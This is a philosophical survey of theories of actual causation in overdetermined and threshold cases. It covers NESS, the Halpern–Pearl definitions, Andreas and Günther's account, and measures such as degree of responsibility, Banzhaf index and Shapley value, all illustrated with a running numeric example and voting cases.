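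Wright and Puppe disagree about such cases. Suppose we raise a to 4, keep b at 2 and remove c. Now a is sufficient alone, so b appears redundant. Wright would describe a as "at least 2", which is true, and put it in a set with b. Together they guarantee a total of at least 4, and b is needed to get above 3.5, so b is a cause. He argues that it can't matter causally which source supplied which part of the total. Puppe won't allow a to be described as "at least 2" when it was actually larger, so for her b is not a cause.

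Wright has also proposed a simpler method, which requires only the general law to be minimal. In the running example, the law is that inputs totalling more than 3.5 turn the output on. Any input that helped to satisfy this law on the occasion was a cause, even if the total was higher than necessary. This method removes the need to search for sets, but we must know the law and which inputs helped to satisfy it. That is easy for a three-term sum and may be difficult for a real injury.

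### Preemption and Beckers's repair

Suppose the first fire destroys the house before the second arrives. The second fire, together with oxygen and fuel, also looks like a sufficient set, so NESS seems to count it as a cause. Wright answers that the set lacked one condition, a house still standing when the second fire arrived. He and Puppe give a similar answer about someone who drinks a poison with no antidote and is beheaded before it takes effect. They say that drinking the poison guaranteed her death, but the process by which poison kills was never completed.

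Wright calls this kind of guarantee lawful sufficiency and distinguishes it from causal sufficiency, which requires every condition of the relevant causal law to be in place. In *Causation and the Law*, Fumerton and Kress (2001) report that most scholars consider NESS an improvement on Hart and Honoré, but they themselves find Wright's use of "necessary" and "sufficient" ambiguous. The ambiguity matters in cases of preemption, because if we need to know which causal process was completed before we can apply the test, we may already need to know the cause.

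Beckers (2021), in *Causal Sufficiency and Actual Causation*, tries to define sufficiency precisely with structural equations. He combines six definitions of causal sufficiency with two interpretations of necessity, which gives twelve definitions of actual causation. One turns out to be equivalent to Halpern's most recent definition. Beckers prefers another, under which X is a cause of Y if two conditions hold:

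- Together with some set W of other conditions, X is sufficient for Y along a causal network, meaning through a particular set of connected variables.
- If X had a certain other value, X and W would not be sufficient for Y along any part of that network.

In a model where the inputs feed the output directly, we can take a as X and let W contain only b. With a at 3 and b at 2, the output is on whether c is present or absent. With a at 0 and b still at 2, the output isn't guaranteed, because c might be absent, so a is a cause. d is not a cause, because changing it never makes a sufficient set insufficient.

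The network matters in cases of preemption. The first fire's route to the ruined house is complete, but the second fire's route requires flames to reach a standing house, which never happened. Tying sufficiency to a route can therefore exclude the second fire without first deciding which fire was the cause. This works only if the model includes the arrival of each fire. If the equations record only that the house burns when at least one fire starts, they represent merging fires and preempted fires identically, so no definition based on them could distinguish the two cases.

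Beckers starts from the idea of a necessary element of a sufficient set, then compares the resulting definitions on examples. He doesn't expect examples alone to settle which definition is right, because there are too many and people's intuitions about them conflict. Most of his examples come from Halpern and Pearl, and he largely adopts their judgments to avoid relying on his own. He concludes that his preferred definition does better than theirs.

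### Is any individual a cause?

Wright (2021) claims in *Identifying and Assigning Liability Among Multiple Legally Responsible Causes* that academics generally accept the NESS analysis. Others deny that the individual factors in an overdetermined case are causes. Mackie holds that only the two fires together caused the house to burn. The legal scholar Friedrich Toepel also denies that either fire was a cause, and suspects that a closer look at such cases would show that one factor acted first. Wright and Puppe reply that fires can merge before they reach the house, in which case neither arrives first. Similarly, when inputs enter a single sum, none of them acts first.

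They also call it illogical to treat a group as a cause while denying that its members are. I don't think this is obvious, since a crowd can surround a building although no member does. But anyone who calls only the group a cause still has to explain what its members did. Swanson's *Indeterminacy in Causation* reports a dilemma that Schaffer poses for this view. If the members individually cause nothing, the group's power is mysterious, and if each of them causes part of the effect, it is hard to see why they aren't causes. The group's power is less mysterious when there is a threshold, because each member adds a known amount to the total. Someone who calls only the group a cause can accept that *a* supplied 3 of the 7 units. The disagreement is then mainly about whether supplying part of a sufficient total makes something a cause.

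Swanson rejects both options. When two stones break a window, he thinks it is indeterminate for each stone whether it was a cause, but definitely true that the window broke because one or the other was thrown. He compares this to a leaf on the border between green and another colour, which is definitely either green or not green even if neither description is definitely true.

His main argument is that calling both stones causes makes the case too similar to one in which a window breaks only if two stones hit it. Stopping one stone would save the window in the second case but not in the first, and he thinks our causal judgments should reflect this difference. He sees a similar difference in praise. If two people work hard on a project and either person's work would have been enough, both deserve praise, but not quite the praise a sole cause would deserve.

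These differences are real, but we can describe them without indeterminate causes by calling both stones causes and adding that neither was necessary. Swanson's proposal also fits stones better than thresholds. Each possible answer to "which stone did it?" is a stone that could have broken the window alone, whereas no single input in the running example could have turned the output on. The corresponding definite truth is that the output was on because at least two of a, b and c were present.

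Berker's objection is specific to voting. He argues that votes ground a result, which means they make it the case without causing it. Socrates' death made Xanthippe a widow, but no causal process travelled from him to her. Similarly, if most people in a room are right-handed, facts about the individual people make this true, with no mechanism or delay. Berker thinks votes make a candidate the winner in the same way.

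If so, the but-for test was never the right test for votes. If you and I are both in a room, my being there makes it true that someone is in the room, even though this would still be true if I left. Berker concludes that a vote can help determine the winner whatever the size of the majority, and that no vote is decisive, even in a one-vote win. Wright and Puppe also deny that voting rules are causal laws. They argue that a result has real effects only when people recognise it and act on it, but they still use NESS to analyse votes.

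Berker's argument doesn't extend to pollution or fire, which do harm through physical processes. It may apply to one step of the car example, if the total push on the car is just the individual pushes taken together. The pushes would then ground the total, and the total would cause the car to move. In the running example, removing a changes the total from 7 to 4, so the exact total depends on a, but the total exceeds 3.5 either way. If the inputs ground the total, a can help make it true both that the total is 7 and that it exceeds 3.5.

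## Dependence under altered circumstances: the Halpern–Pearl definitions

In the running example, removing a turns the output off only if another input is already absent, so the output depends on a, but only in circumstances that didn't hold. Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl built a family of definitions of actual cause on this kind of dependence. A contingency is an imagined setting of the other factors, and the definitions differ mainly in which contingencies they allow.

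Halpern and Pearl's first joint definition of causation dates from 2001. Their *Causes and Explanations* (in a copy dated 2013) illustrates it with two arsonists who drop lit matches in different parts of a dry forest. Either match alone would burn down the whole forest, so the fire doesn't depend on either match. But if the second match had not been lit, the fire would have depended on the first, and this makes the first match a cause.

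Halpern and Pearl defend asking what would have happened without the second match, even though it was alight. They argue that a model with separate equations already allows such suppositions, because each equation describes a mechanism that could fail on its own. For example, the second arsonist's matchbox might have fallen into a creek. This argument shows that the supposition makes sense, but not that dependence under it amounts to causation. To support that claim, they rely on the definition's intuitive appeal and on how well it handles examples.

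### The conditions

In Halpern and Pearl's notation, M is a structural model and u is the background that fixes its starting values. The candidate cause X can be one variable or several, x is its actual value, and φ is the effect. The symbol ∧ means "and", ¬ means "not", and square brackets contain interventions. So (M, u) ⊨ [X ← x′]¬φ means that, in this model and background, φ would not have occurred if X had been set to x′.

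The 2001 definition has three conditions:

- AC1: (M, u) ⊨ (X = x) ∧ φ. The candidate cause and the effect both actually occurred.
- AC2: We can divide the variables into two groups, Z (which includes X) and W, and find values x′ for X and w′ for W that meet two requirements:
  - (a) (M, u) ⊨ [X ← x′, W ← w′]¬φ. With W at w′, changing X prevents the effect.
  - (b) (M, u) ⊨ [X ← x, W ← w′, Z′ ← z*]φ for every subset Z′ of Z, where z* stands for actual values. With W at w′ and X unchanged, the effect still occurs, even if we return any of the variables in Z to their actual values.
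- AC3: X is minimal. No smaller part of X meets AC1 and AC2.

Z contains the process that leads from cause to effect, and W contains the other variables. AC2(a) is the but-for test under a contingency, and by itself it would count too many events as causes. Suppose Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle and Suzy's arrives first. Without Suzy's throw, the breakage would have depended on Billy's, so his throw would count as a cause under AC2(a) alone.

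AC2(b) prevents this, provided that the model has a separate variable for whether Billy's rock hits the bottle. The variable's actual value is 0. If we remove Suzy's throw, let Billy throw, and return that variable to 0, the bottle stays whole, so AC2(b) fails. No other contingency makes Billy's throw a cause. AC3 excludes irrelevant additions. Without it, if lighting a match caused a fire, lighting the match and sneezing would also be a cause.

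Halpern and Pearl tightened the definition in 2005 because of a counterexample by Hopkins and Pearl. One man loads a gun for a second man, who doesn't fire it, and a third man shoots a prisoner dead with his own gun. Loading the unfired gun was clearly not a cause of the death. But in the contingency where the second man fires and the third doesn't, the prisoner dies only if the first man loads the gun, so the 2001 definition makes the loading a cause. The 2005 definition replaces AC2(b) with a stricter requirement:

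(M, u) ⊨ [X ← x, W′ ← w′, Z′ ← z*]φ for every subset W′ of W and every subset Z′ of Z

The effect must now occur under each part of the contingency as well as under the whole. If we take away only the third man's shot, the second man still doesn't fire and the prisoner lives, so the loading fails the test. Hitchcock thinks the 2001 definition could handle the case with a more detailed model.

Halpern (2015), in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality*, restricts contingencies further. His modified definition keeps AC1 and AC3 but replaces all of AC2 with one requirement. For some set of variables W, whose actual values are w*, and some value x′ of X:

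(M, u) ⊨ [X ← x′, W ← w*]¬φ

We may now hold other variables at their actual values, but not set them to different ones. This still gives the right answer about the bottle. If we hold "Billy's rock hits" at its actual value of 0 and take away Suzy's throw, the bottle survives, so her throw is a cause. Holding variables at their actual values never makes the breakage depend on Billy's throw, so his is not a cause.

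Halpern and Pearl had considered and rejected this restriction in their earlier work because they thought that some causes show up only when other variables take values they didn't actually have. The two arsonists are such a case. Under the modified definition, neither match alone is a cause of the fire, but the two together are, and each is *part of a cause*. Halpern suggests that what people ordinarily call causes often correspond to these parts.

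He also proves that all three definitions count any single but-for cause as a cause, and that every part of a cause under the modified definition is a cause under both earlier ones.

### The running example under each definition

To test whether a is a cause under the 2001 definition, we can put b in W and set b to 0. Z then contains a, c and the output.

- AC1 holds, because a is 3 and the output is on.
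- AC2(a) holds, because setting a to 0 leaves only c, and a total of 2 turns the output off.
- AC2(b) holds, because with a at 3 and b at 0 the total is 5. The output is on, and returning c or the output to its actual value changes nothing.
- AC3 holds, because a is a single variable.

So a is a cause. The 2005 definition also requires the output to stay on if we return b to 2, and it does, because the total is then 7. The same reasoning shows that b and c are causes. With c at 0, for example, the total is 5 with b and 3 without it.

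Under the modified definition, we have to leave b and c at 2 when we test a. Setting a to 0 gives a total of 4, so a is not a cause. Setting both a and b to 0 gives 2, and neither change is enough without the other, so a and b together are a cause. The same is true of a and c, and of b and c. All three together are not a cause, because any two are enough. Each input is therefore part of two different causes.

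These are the same three pairs that the NESS test produced, but in general the groups differ. A NESS set is a smallest group that is enough for the effect, whereas a cause under the modified definition is a smallest group whose removal prevents it. If seven polluters each release one unit and five units are needed, a NESS set has five members and a cause under the modified definition has three.

The earlier definitions let us shrink the margin below a's contribution by removing b. The modified definition leaves the margin at 3.5 and requires a group that contributes at least that much, such as b and c.

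Some related definitions fail to recognize a threshold cause once the model has a separate variable for the total. In an example from Halpern, two people vote for a measure that needs only one vote, and a machine counts the votes. To show that one vote mattered, we have to remove the other, which changes the machine's count from 2 to 1. An earlier definition of Pearl's and one discussed by the philosopher Ned Hall don't allow a contingency to disturb the path from cause to effect, so under them neither vote is a cause. The Halpern–Pearl definitions allow this as long as the final outcome stays the same. In the running example, removing b changes the sum from 7 to 5, but the output stays on.

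Adding variables can also change what the modified definition counts as a cause. Suppose the model uses separate variables to record which total turned the output on, "on at 4", "on at 5" and "on at 7", and the output is on if any of them is 1. Only "on at 7" is actually 1. If we hold the other two at 0 and remove a, the total drops to 4 but "on at 4" stays at 0, so the output goes off and a is now a cause by itself.

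Halpern discusses a similar change to a forest fire started by lightning and a match, and calls it a feature. A modeller who distinguishes a fire started by both from a fire started by one evidently cares how the fire started, and without the lightning it would have started differently. Halpern also accepts that if the only added variable is "match without lightning", the lightning is a cause and the match is not even part of one, under all three definitions. This is harder to accept as a claim about the fire, because lightning and match still play symmetrical roles in whether the forest burns, and the asymmetry comes entirely from the modeller's interests.

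### Which alternative values count

Each variable in a model has a set of possible values, and AC2(a) requires only that *some* value of X prevents the effect. Lewis considered only alterations not too distant from what happened. The Halpern–Pearl definitions have no such limit, so whoever chooses the possible values decides how distant an alternative can be.

If a could have been −0.5, which is low enough to turn the output off, it is a but-for cause and so a cause under all three definitions. If a can only be 0 or 3, it isn't a but-for cause.

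An input that worked against the result can become a cause in the same way. With e = −1 added to the three inputs, the total is 6. If e could have been −4, the total could have been 3, so e's being −1 is a but-for cause of the output's being on. "The output was on because e was −1 rather than −4" sounds less wrong than "e turned the output on." Halpern and Pearl allow for such contrasts, as in the claim that Susan fell because she ran to class rather than walked. Naming the alternative makes the claim clearer, though someone still has to choose that alternative. Halpern and Pearl credit Hitchcock with observing that naming it also helps to show which values the model should include.

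The range of the *other* inputs causes a more serious problem. Suppose that the input d, which has been idle so far, now adds 0.2 to the sum, raising the total to 7.2. If every input can only be present or absent, a, b and c can add up to 0, 2, 3, 4, 5 or 7. For d to be pivotal, they would have to total more than 3.3 but no more than 3.5. They never do, so d isn't a cause under any of the definitions.

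Now suppose that b can also be 0.4. If we set b to 0.4 and c to 0, the others total 3.4. The output is on with d, at 3.6, and off without it, so AC2(a) holds. AC2(b) holds because the output is on at 3.6. The 2005 version also holds, since returning b to 2 gives a total of 5.2 and returning c to 2 gives 5.6. Under both earlier definitions, d is now a cause, although neither its value nor the way it feeds into the sum has changed.

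Under the modified definition, d is still not a cause, because removing it leaves 7. It is also not part of a cause, because any group that includes d and can turn the output off also includes two of a, b and c, and removing those two alone would turn the output off.

The outcome depends on which values b can take. In the table, a can be 0 or 3, c can be 0 or 2, and d can be 0 or 0.2.

| Possible values of b | 2001 | 2005 | Modified |
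|---|---|---|---|
| 0 or 2 | d is not a cause | d is not a cause | d is not part of a cause |
| 0, 0.4 or 2 | d is a cause | d is a cause | d is not part of a cause |
| 0, 2 or 3.4 | d is a cause | d is not a cause | d is not part of a cause |
| 0.4 or 2 | d is a cause | d is a cause | d is part of a cause |

The third row has the same structure as the unfired gun. With a and c at 0 and b raised to 3.4, d is pivotal. But if we remove a and c without raising b, the total is 2.2 and the output is off, so this contingency fails the 2005 test.

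In the last row, b can't fall below 0.4. Lowering b to 0.4 and removing c leaves 3.6, and the output turns off only if we also remove d. Together, b, c and d are a minimal cause, so d is part of a cause. The modified definition doesn't let us change b while we test d alone, but it does let us change b as part of the group, so b's range matters under this definition too.

Values other than 0.4 also work. If b can take any value from 0 to 2, we can set it to 0.5 and c to 0, so that the other inputs total exactly 3.5. Any positive d, however small, then turns the output on. Someone who thinks, as Dyrkolbotn suggests, that everything that contributed was a cause will be glad that d counts as one, since it did supply 0.2. But they should still be uncomfortable that this depends on a value b never had.

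Halpern illustrates the same difficulty with two companies that pollute a river. One dumps 100 kilograms and the other 60. 80 kilograms is enough to kill the fish, so the larger polluter is a but-for cause. Under the 2001 and 2005 definitions, the smaller one is also a cause if the larger could have dumped an amount between 21 and 79 kilograms, but not if it could only have dumped 0 or 100. Under the modified definition, only the larger is a cause.

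Halpern doesn't think the right answer is clear. He notes that the law would typically treat the smaller company as a contributing cause, but questions whether this should depend on how much the other company could have dumped. He suggests turning to degrees of responsibility and blame instead. Wright's version of NESS gives the legal answer more directly, because once we describe the larger discharge as "at least 20 kilograms", the smaller one is needed to reach 80.

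### Votes with a third candidate

*Actual causation and simple voting scenarios* (Livengood 2013) raises a similar problem about elections. Suppose candidate A beats candidate B by 17 votes to 2. Under the 2001 and 2005 definitions, each vote for A is a cause of A's victory and neither vote for B is. But if there is also a candidate C, for whom nobody votes, the two votes for B become causes of A's victory, as Halpern explains.

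This result comes from the contingency in which eight of A's supporters vote for C, leaving A with 9 votes, C with 8 and B with 2. If one of B's supporters also switched to C, A and C would tie. That person's vote for B keeps A ahead, so it is a cause of A's win.

Any vote for B is a vote withheld from C, as a defender could point out, and that would matter in a close race between A and C, but nobody voted for C here. Adding the third candidate has the same effect as letting b be 0.4, because the new alternative makes an otherwise ineffective factor pivotal in some remote circumstance.

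The modified definition avoids this result. Any eight of A's supporters are a cause, because B would have won 10–9 if all eight had voted for B. No group that includes one of B's supporters is minimal, since changing the votes of eight of A's supporters is already enough.

Glymour and colleagues (2010) use a more unusual voting rule in "Actual causation: a stone soup essay". Five people on a ranch vote on whether to go on a round-up or stay by the campfire. If the first two agree, they decide. If the last four agree and the first person disagrees with them, the first person decides. Otherwise the majority wins. In the example, the first two vote to go and the other three vote to stay, so they all go.

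Under the 2001 and 2005 definitions, all five votes are causes of the decision to go, including the three votes to stay. Under the modified definition, the first person's vote is the only one that is a cause by itself. Halpern's intuition is that only the first two votes were causes. He gets this result under all three definitions by adding variables for the part of the rule that decided the outcome.

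Without those variables, calling something part of a cause doesn't help much. If the second and third voters had both voted the other way, the majority would have chosen to stay, and neither change would have been enough alone. The third person's vote to stay is therefore part of a cause of the decision to go. In the running example, a is also part of a cause, so being part of a cause doesn't show that a factor supported the result.

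Glymour and colleagues conclude that the method is flawed, not just particular definitions. Philosophers devise a case, consult their intuitions and revise the definition to fit. The essay argues that there is no reason to treat those intuitions as a standard of correctness, and that little psychological research has examined whether the theories describe how people judge. It also objects that most theories ignore how a system's state changes over time. Glymour and colleagues don't deny that a correct account may exist, but they don't expect this method to find it.

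Halpern agrees that he can't prove any definition is the right one, and aims to show that his is useful. Hitchcock goes further and suggests that actual causation may be like justice, a many-sided and partly subjective concept that can't be defined precisely. He doesn't think this threatens causal knowledge in general. He is clearly right about the running example, since people who disagree about whether a is a cause still agree about the arithmetic.

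### The same equations with different verdicts

An assassin has poison but decides not to use it. A bodyguard, unaware of this, puts an antidote in the victim's coffee, and the victim survives. Most people would deny that the antidote caused the survival. Yet the equation for survival has the same form as the one for the two arsonists. The victim survives if there is no poison or if there is an antidote, just as the forest burns if either match is lit, and in each case both conditions hold.

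Any definition that uses only the equations and the actual values must give the same result in both cases. Under the 2001 and 2005 definitions, the antidote is a cause of survival because survival depends on it in the contingency where the assassin uses the poison. Under the modified definition, the antidote and the absence of poison are each part of a cause. Halpern finds this not so unreasonable but accepts that intuitions may differ.

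His earlier response was to add information about what normally happens. In *Defaults and Normality in Causal Structures*, Halpern (2008) concludes from such cases that causality must involve more than the structural equations, and adds a theory of defaults to the equations. In the version he later developed with Hitchcock, a contingency counts only if the resulting situation is at least as normal as the actual one. A situation with poison and no antidote doesn't meet that standard, so the antidote is no longer a cause.

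Normality doesn't resolve every case, though. Suppose an engineer flips a switch that sends a train down the right-hand track instead of the left, and the tracks rejoin before the station. Under the 2001 and 2005 definitions, the flip can be a cause of the train's arrival, because it would have mattered if the left-hand track had been blocked. Normality excludes this contingency, since blocked tracks are unusual. But if both tracks are blocked and the train doesn't arrive, the contingency in which one is clear is more normal than what happened, so the flip is a cause of the train's failure to arrive. Halpern credits this objection to Schumacher and notes that the modified definition avoids both results when the model has a variable for whether each track is blocked.

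Another, more general objection is that if normality helps to determine what caused what, causation depends on more than the objective facts in the model. In *Essential Structure for Causal Models*, McDonald observes that philosophers with realist sympathies have reason to resist this. Instead of appealing to normality, she proposes a principle for deciding which models are suitable for analysing actual causation.

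This objection has less force if the purpose is to match what people ordinarily call a cause, because people's judgments may well depend on norms. But the theories should then fit the evidence about those judgments, and *Following the FAD* reports that they don't fit it well. The paper describes tests of the 2005 definition and two theories that add normality, using variations on a simple scenario from the literature, and none of the three matched people's answers in several of the variations. It offers a repair for the two normality theories, based on the idea that ordinary causal claims are partly claims about responsibility.

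Defaults are even harder to apply to a sum of numbers. To keep a as a cause and exclude d, we would have to treat b = 0 as normal enough to consider and b = 0.4 as too abnormal. Nothing in the sum supports that ranking, which would reinstate the assumption that inputs are either present or absent.

### Removing information instead of causes

Andreas and Günther (2022) argue in *Actual Causation* against using contingencies, because they solve some cases only by creating errors in others. In one of their examples, a boulder comes loose and rolls towards a hiker, who sees it, ducks and continues the hike. It seems wrong to say that the boulder's coming loose caused the hike to continue. But suppose we hold fixed that the boulder is rolling towards the hiker, and imagine that it never came loose. In the model, the hiker ducks only if the boulder comes loose, so it hits the hiker and the hike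 ends. Because the boulder was actually rolling, even the modified definition allows this contingency, so the boulder's coming loose counts as a cause under all three definitions.

Their alternative doesn't involve imagining that the cause was absent. It starts by discarding information about what happened until the model no longer settles whether the effect occurred. The equations remain, but some of the actual values become unknown. If adding the candidate cause then guarantees the effect, the candidate may be a cause. Their definition for single events has three conditions:

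- C1: The candidate cause and the effect both occurred.
- C2: Some of the actual facts leave it open whether the effect occurred, but adding the candidate by intervention guarantees it. This must remain so if we also set any other variables to their actual values.
- C3: No selection of the actual facts that leaves the effect open would guarantee it if we added the candidate's *absence*.

C2 excludes backups by setting variables to their actual values. Billy's throw could break the bottle only if his rock hit it, and it didn't. C3 excludes switches such as the one on the railway, where the train can reach the station whether or not the switch is flipped.

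The boulder fails C2. To leave open whether the hike continues, we have to forget that the hiker was out hiking, and a loose boulder doesn't guarantee that anyone is hiking.

Two soldiers shoot a prisoner at the same moment, and either bullet alone would be fatal. We can forget both shots and the death. Adding either shot back then guarantees the death, so each shot is a cause. Andreas and Günther extend the analysis to groups, which makes the two shots together a cause as well. Under the 2001 and 2005 definitions, only the individual shots are causes, while under the modified definition only the pair is. Andreas and Günther find both answers reasonable and see no need to choose between them.

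Their definition covers only events that either occur or don't, so we can apply it to the running example if each input is present or absent. Suppose we know that b is present but not whether a or c is, so the output could be on or off. Adding a guarantees a total of at least 5, so C2 holds. C3 also holds, because without a we would need to know that both b and c are present, and that would already settle the output. So a is a cause, and by similar reasoning so are b and c. Each pair is also a cause. To check a and b together, we can assume only that c is present, since adding either a or b then guarantees that the output is on.

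If inputs can only be present or absent, d = 0.2 is not a cause, because no selection of facts leaves the output undetermined until we add d. Andreas and Günther say that a few modifications would extend the analysis to variables with more values. If such an extension kept some actual values and left out the others, it would never set b to 0.4. But it would still need a list of the values that an omitted input might have. If b could not be lower than 0.4, knowing that a is 3 and adding d would guarantee a total of at least 3.6.

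The antidote remains a problem for Andreas and Günther, since their analysis also uses only equations and actual values. They admit this and call the analysis incomplete. They reject defaults as a remedy, citing Blanchard and Schaffer's argument that theories with defaults still face counterexamples and invite new ones. They think the analysis needs to distinguish events from absences, because the antidote is paired with an absence of poison, whereas both soldiers fired. This distinction would separate the antidote from the soldiers without affecting a, b and c, all of which are present.

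## Degrees of causation: responsibility and voting power

The 2001 and 2005 definitions count every winning vote as a cause of the result in both an 11–0 election and a 6–5 election. Chockler and Halpern's *Responsibility and Blame* gives each cause a number to express the difference between the two elections.

### Distance from being pivotal

The degree of responsibility of a cause is

1/(k + 1)

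where k is the smallest number of other variables that we have to change before the effect depends on the candidate. The changes must form a contingency that the 2001 conditions allow. A but-for cause has degree 1, because k is 0, and anything that isn't a cause has degree 0.

In the 6–5 election, each winning vote therefore has degree 1. In the 11–0 election, five other voters must switch sides before any one vote is pivotal, so k is 5 and each vote has degree 1/6. If the result were 1001–0, each vote would have degree 1/501.

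In the running example, removing one other input is enough to make a, b or c pivotal. So k is 1 for each input, and each has degree 1/2. The larger contribution from a doesn't raise its degree, because k counts how many variables change, regardless of how much each contributes.

A small contribution can also have a fairly high degree of responsibility. When d added only 0.2 to the sum, it was a cause under the 2001 definition if b could take the value 0.4. Its degree is then 1/3, because we have to change both b and c to make d pivotal. This is two-thirds of a's degree, although d contributed only one-fifteenth as much. If b can only be 0 or 2, d's degree is 0. Halpern hoped that degrees of responsibility would help with the smaller of two polluters, whose status as a cause depended on how much the larger one could have dumped. But the degree depends on this too, since it is 1/2 if the larger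 polluter could have dumped a suitable intermediate amount and 0 otherwise.

The degree can also depend on how much detail the model includes. If the model of Suzy's and Billy's rocks records only the two throws and the breakage, Suzy's throw has degree 1/2. If it also records whether each rock hits, her throw has degree 1, because holding "Billy's rock hits" at 0 changes no actual value. Chockler and Halpern point out that this contingency is odd, because Billy's perfectly accurate throw would have to miss. If we rule it out, Suzy's degree returns to 1/2. Halpern (2014), in *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame*, doesn't consider this dependence on the model a problem, because he thinks people should argue about which model fits the facts, as they already do in court.

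An engineer may welcome a low degree. Suppose a program must meet some condition at least once, and it does so in three of its states. Each state then has degree 1/3, and the program still satisfies the requirement if any two of them fail.

Finding k can be hard in a large model. If every variable has two values, we can repeatedly ask whether some contingency with at most m changes works, choosing m each time to halve the range of possible values for k. This takes few questions, but each belongs to a class of problems for which nobody knows a method that is fast in every case. Chockler and Halpern show that the task is even harder when variables can have more than two values.

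### Responsibility under uncertainty

The degree of responsibility assumes that we know what happened and how the system works. Chockler and Halpern define the degree of blame for an agent who is unsure of either. It is the average degree of responsibility over the situations that the agent considers possible before acting, weighted by how likely the agent thinks each one is.

Suppose ten marksmen fire at a prisoner, and only one of them has live bullets. That marksman has degree of responsibility 1 for the death, and the others have 0. If they all know that only one rifle has live bullets and think it equally likely to be anyone's, each has degree of blame 1/10. Neither number measures moral responsibility, since neither depends on the agent's intentions or on what else the agent could have done.

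Someone who supplies input a might likewise not know whether b and c are present. If each is equally likely to be present or absent, there are four equally likely situations. With both present, a has degree 1/2. With exactly one present, a is pivotal and has degree 1. With neither, the output is off and a has degree 0. The degree of blame is the average over the four situations, (1/2 + 1 + 1 + 0)/4 = 5/8.

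### Counting combinations

A factor's Banzhaf index is the share of all combinations of the other factors in which it is pivotal. It comes from the study of voting power and bears the name of the lawyer John Banzhaf. With n factors, each either present or absent, the other factors have 2^(n−1) combinations. For input a there are four:

| b | c | Total without a | Total with a | Is a pivotal? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
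| absent | absent | 0 | 3 | no |
| present | absent | 2 | 5 | yes |
| absent | present | 2 | 5 | yes |
| present | present | 4 | 7 | no |

So a has an index of 1/2. Input b is pivotal when exactly one of a and c is present, so its index is also 1/2, and the same goes for c. The idle input d is never pivotal, so its index is 0. This holds even if d adds 0.2, as long as every input is either fully present or absent.

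In a committee of eleven, a member's vote is pivotal when the other ten split 5–5. If those ten vote at random, the chance of this is 252/1024, or about 0.25. With 1,001 voters, the chance is about 0.025, still far above the 1/501 degree of responsibility that each voter has for a unanimous result.

The index is the same for every voter whether the committee splits 11–0 or 6–5, because it depends on the voting rule and not on the votes cast. Only the last row of the table above describes the actual case, where a isn't pivotal. The other rows show whether a would be pivotal if the others had voted differently.

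Averaging does have an advantage when a factor matters only in a remote circumstance. Suppose again that d adds 0.2 and b can be 0, 0.4 or 2. The other three inputs have 12 combinations, and d is pivotal in only one of them, where a is present, b is 0.4 and c is absent. The Banzhaf count therefore gives d a score of 1/12, while its degree of responsibility is 1/3. One suitable contingency is enough to give d that degree of responsibility, whereas the Banzhaf count also includes the eleven combinations in which d makes no difference.

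### Dividing the result

The Banzhaf indices of a, b and c add up to 1.5, so they can't be shares of a single result. The Shapley value, which the economist Lloyd Shapley introduced in the 1950s, does divide the result into shares. Imagine that the factors arrive one at a time, and record how much each changes the outcome on arrival. A factor's Shapley value is the average of this change over all possible orders of arrival:

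φᵢ = Σ [s! (n − s − 1)! / n!] × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

The sum runs over every set S of factors that doesn't contain i, s is the number of factors in S, and v(S) is the outcome when only the factors in S are present. The first bracket is the share of orders in which exactly the members of S arrive before i.

Any two of the three inputs are enough to turn the output on, but one alone is not, so the second input to arrive always turns it on. The inputs can arrive in six orders, and each comes second in two of them, so each has a Shapley value of 1/3. Adding the idle input d doesn't change these values, and d gets 0.

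The values always add up to the difference between the outcome with all the factors and the outcome with none. If we divide the total of 7 the same way, a gets 3 and b and c get 2 each. With the hard threshold, all three get equal values, because the extra unit from a never decides whether the output is on.

In the smooth version, the Shapley value gives a about 0.41 and b and c about 0.29 each, close to their shares of the total. Removing one input at a time gave b and c almost nothing. The Shapley value does better because it also includes the changes b and c make when another input is missing.

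| Measure | a, b or c | Idle d | A winning vote, 11–0 | A winning vote, 6–5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Degree of responsibility | 1/2 | 0 | 1/6 | 1 |
| Banzhaf index | 1/2 | 0 | about 0.25 | about 0.25 |
| Shapley value for the voting rule | 1/3 | 0 | 1/11 | 1/11 |

The degree of responsibility is useful for measuring how close the actual result came to depending on a factor. The Banzhaf index is useful before the event, or for comparing voting rules, because it measures how often a factor would matter. The Shapley value is useful for dividing a fixed amount of credit or cost. In a 6–5 election, for instance, dividing the credit equally among the six winning voters gives each 1/6, although the result depended on every one of their votes.

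### When one vote changes another

The Banzhaf index counts a vote as pivotal if changing it while keeping the others fixed would change the result. Beisbart and Bovens (2009), in *How to make a difference*, object that the other votes often would not have stayed the same. Suppose three people decide by majority, B always copies A, and all three vote no. A's vote isn't pivotal by this test, because changing it alone would still leave a 2–1 majority against. But if A had voted yes, B would have too, and the motion would have passed.

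Beisbart and Bovens therefore let a change in one vote spread to any votes that it influences. On this occasion A has a voting power of 1. B and C have none, because neither influences anyone else's vote, and changing either vote alone would leave two votes against.

They also define a general measure for when nobody knows how people will vote. It is the probability that the result would change if a voter changed sides, allowing for all the effects on other votes. If A and B each vote yes half the time, B agrees with A 90% of the time, and C votes independently and evenly, A's power is 0.9. B's power is 0.5, because B can change the result only when A and C disagree. C's power is 0.1, because C can change it only when A and B disagree.

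If no vote influences another, the measure equals the ordinary probability of being pivotal, even if some votes are correlated for other reasons. It therefore changes nothing in the running example, where the inputs don't affect each other. But if b were present only because a was, removing a would also remove b, and the remaining total of 2 would turn the output off. On the actual occasion, a would have a power of 1, and b and c would each have 0. The degree of responsibility of a would also rise to 1, for the same reason.

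### Ranking causes by normality

The measures so far treat every change to the other factors as equally reasonable, or weight the changes by probability. Halpern and Hitchcock (2013), in *Graded Causation and Defaults*, instead grade causes by normality. They call a situation a witness for a cause if the effect doesn't occur in it once we change the candidate and set up a suitable contingency. They then rank causes by comparing the most normal witness for each, which gives an order but no numerical scores.

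In one of their examples, a professor and an administrative assistant each take a pen from a receptionist's desk. The rules allow assistants to take pens but not professors. Later the receptionist needs to write down an important message and finds no pens left. Either person could have prevented the problem by leaving their pen, so both are but-for causes with degree of responsibility 1. But a situation in which the professor obeys the rule is more normal than one in which the assistant passes up a permitted pen, so the professor ranks higher as a cause.

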